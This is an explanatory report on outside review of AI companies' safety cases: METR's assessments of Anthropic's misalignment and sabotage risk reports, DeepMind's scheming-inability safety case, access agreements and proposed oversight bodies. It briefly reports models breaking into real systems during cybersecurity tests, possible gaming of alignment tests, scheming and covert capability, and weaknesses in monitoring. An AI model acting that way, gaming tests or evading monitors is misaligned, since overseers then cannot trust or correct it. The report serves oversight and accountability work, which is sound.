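Outsiders can examine a model that a company uses only internally if the company gives them access, which both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do in 2026. Most of the published findings come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR's reviews mostly assess whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, and only indirectly address who inside the company saw that evidence.

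### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from AI that automates research. Anthropic planned changes to both reports, and each time METR published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences. Readers can therefore see METR's initial objections, which they cannot do for any company's internal review.

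In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after reading Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

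Anthropic based this part of its report on eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting against people's wishes without being noticed. Another was that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment was very unlikely. Others were about safeguards that would probably prevent a catastrophe.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers were much less reassured by safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

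An approval based on a model's limited abilities lasts only until the next model, which will be stronger and need a new argument. METR's agreement is also weaker support than it may seem, because its reviewers read the same document as Anthropic's leaders. They could find faults in the argument but could not discover problems in the model that Anthropic's testers had missed.

### Eleven weeks of access

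Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for its next assessment, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which affects how much time anyone has to review each new model.

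METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The main evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

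An assessor with only interviews and polls, and no test scores, would have formed a very different impression. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, though that estimate does not measure how fast the whole company moves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic could redact anything not already public and chose to remove it. METR was free to disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell roughly which evidence they are taking on trust.

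Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the danger METR was worried about. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but it doesn't explain why a government evaluator shouldn't read them. McCandlish was also the executive in charge of the policy to which METR's findings applied, and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

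The policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.)

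METR also had both versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

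Anthropic's public sentence fairly reported its best estimate but, like the invented team lead's "3%", left out the details that mattered: how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced this decision, but McCandlish had already promised the company would publish its own analysis.

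In October, METR judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. In November, it found those abilities growing about twice as fast as before, which makes the two findings more worrying together than separately.

### What a fresh look can catch

Preparing for an outside review can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts METR had requested, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe.

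Outsiders can also catch problems without any special access if a company publishes its reasoning. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
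2. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, each working about one day a week for three months. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed concerns, so nobody started from a colleague's answer. Nearly all the hospital double-checks lacked this kind of independence.

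The reviewers challenged the first step by looking for cases of severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. A single change went through a privileged system, and the ordinary controls failed.

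CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was well below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers set because DeepMind had given no figure. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose, but they undermine DeepMind's claim that it would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported that claim with a short comparison to human employees, which it labelled as threat modelling and examples.

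Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. An approval for a few hundred researchers should not extend by default to everyone who works on Search and Android. The safety case also did not list the conditions that would make it invalid, even though it assumed the system lacked some abilities that developers want to improve. The reviewers recommend that companies specify which decision a safety case supports, which system it covers and how long it remains valid.

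The review took about four person-months and needed little help from DeepMind. It found gaps in DeepMind's argument, not evidence that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, which gave them more to criticise than a vaguer one would have.

### The terms of access

Anthropic announced more generous terms in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. In the lowest tier, assessors do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is so far the only assessor in the top tier, where six of its employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally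 privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out the terms, which differ considerably from one assessor to another.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded subversion, whether models have attempted it, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
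| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

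OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on what employees say matters most for a review chain. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. If the hypothetical tester told Apollo that her lead had cut the long sessions from her report, Apollo could ask for both versions of the report and publish the discrepancy if it obtained them. If the lead had only given her a spoken instruction and there was no record of it, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm it.

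This rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or may give only one side of a dispute. But often the only evidence of suppression is what people remember, and here the company would decide whether to confirm it. UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI staff recently saw the company dismiss a researcher who says it faulted the way he communicated with METR.

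Critics also say the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outsiders ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's assessors have short pilot projects, no Slack access and limits on whom they can talk to, and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three dismissed researchers, also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

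OpenAI answers that access has to be balanced against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard terms for such work. It gives each assessor what the investigation needs. In the announcement quoted by ITPro, it describes these agreements as a first phase and argues that only some investigations require sustained on-site work.

These are sensible reasons to begin with a pilot, but a pilot is not what Altman pledged. The follow-up with Transluce, planned to last about eight weeks in early 2027, would come closer to covering the sign-off process because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

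### Proposals for bodies with more power

An assessor with the right to publish can embarrass a company but cannot stop it from deploying a model. Four kinds of proposal would put a permanent checker closer to the deployment decision. The table gives a typical version of each.

| Proposed body | Who would appoint it | What it would see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function | The company's board, which would also control its head's pay and dismissal | Any record or employee in the company | Report to the board |
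| AI ethics board with binding powers | The company at first, for fixed terms; later perhaps the existing members | Safety reports, with a right to question the people who wrote them | Block a release |
| Oversight body for internal deployment | The board, with some members from outside | Test results before staff get a model, and monitoring alerts afterwards | Refuse, limit or withdraw staff access |
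| Government regulator | Elected officials, under a law | Whatever the law obliges companies to hand over, and its own tests | Refuse permission to release |

Internal audit is the most modest of the four bodies, and the most familiar because large banks already have it. Each quarter, an auditor would take a few decisions and compare the tester's logs, the summary the safety group read and the page the executive signed. She would not judge whether the model was safe. Internal audit is the best suited of the four to finding loss of information between levels, and it could detect bypass from the dates alone.

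An ethics board with only advisory power can do little against a determined company except resign. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones after most of its AI ethics board had voted against a trial. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. With binding powers, the board could have blocked the trial by its vote alone. A board with such powers would partly duplicate OpenAI's SSC, which can already halt a release, and Anthropic's LTBT, which can appoint directors. Both companies might gain more by giving those bodies their own staff.

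A body that reviews internal deployment would fill a clearer gap, since companies publish less about their decisions to deploy models internally. Like NASA's technical authority, it should not be responsible for the schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* proposes a related measure, regular outside assessment of the risks from internal use across the industry.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's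 FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

### Would the checkers stay independent?

People who check a company can come to share its interests, which economists call capture. Gyges (2026) makes this argument about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

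Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own test of independence, which includes holding no shares in Anthropic. METR's reviews also contain findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to publicise. This is fairly good evidence against gross capture, but it doesn't rule out a milder kind, because nobody outside METR knows which criticisms its staff might have put more strongly.

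The four proposed bodies are vulnerable to different conflicts of interest. Internal auditors depend on the company for their careers, much as Boeing's employees did when they checked designs for the FAA. If the board appoints and dismisses the head of audit, managers lose that influence over the work, although directors may also want the model launched. The company would choose an ethics board's first members, so they would need fixed terms, no shares in the company and a budget that management cannot cut. Members of an internal deployment body might use the new model every day and be reluctant to give it up, which is a reason to include outsiders.

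Governments have their own interests. Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, complains that the White House already holds up advanced models through an opaque process that depends on officials' whims. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to prove, though it would not remove politics from the decision.

### Do they know enough?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six METR employees can audit a frontier AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. Six people with employee-level access also receive as many documents as employees do, and they will leave some unread. Krell still thinks six people are better than none, and wants the number to grow as the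 models become more capable.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. More staff would not solve this problem. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that standards do not have to rest on the opaque judgement of a few people.

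This objection is serious for an ethics board or a regulator that must decide whether a model is safe. A regulator could hire specialists, but they would also lack settled methods for judging safety. Either body might reject too many models, or defer to the company because it knows more. The objection mostly does not apply to internal audit, because auditors do not need a science of misalignment to check, for example, whether a safety group met before staff began using a model.

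### The cost of delay

Sriram Krishnan, as he was leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, said that a licensing agency would put "sand in the gears". He thought that even several weeks of government delay would probably harm American innovation. Mowshowitz replied that GPT-5.6 had just come out after such a delay, that the delay was annoying but not very important, and that he feared much worse outcomes than losing a few weeks.

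Companies have sometimes accepted longer delays voluntarily. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost a large part of its several-month lead by waiting. Amodei has also called for the government to have the power to block releases, but Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would make such a power extremely hard to use.

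A company that delays alone lets its competitors catch up. A law that applied to every American developer would spread this disadvantage more evenly, though it would not bind foreign developers. The other proposals need not cause much delay, because auditors can work after the decision and an ethics board could have a deadline after which the company may proceed. An internal deployment body would also have to avoid haste, because Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour.

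### Dependence on the company's evidence

All four bodies would rely on what the company measures and keeps. Even an honest company can hand over an incomplete record, as Anthropic would have done if its staff had not noticed the missing transcripts. METR acknowledged a similar weakness in the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report. Participating companies had no right to approve publication, but METR had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

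Assessors can reduce this dependence by running their own tests, and METR has done some of this by attacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Assessors can also interview staff in private. Reuters reports that METR has asked all developers to allow such interviews, let assessors publish promptly and disclose limits on access. An ethics board that receives only management's papers would have neither test results of its own nor private accounts from staff, so it might not use its power to block a release.

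Only a regulator could make full disclosure compulsory, by demanding documents and punishing false statements, but it would still need to know what to ask for. A company's auditors, or an employee who feels safe talking to them, could tell the regulator, for example, that a single line on a slide summarizes a three-page report.
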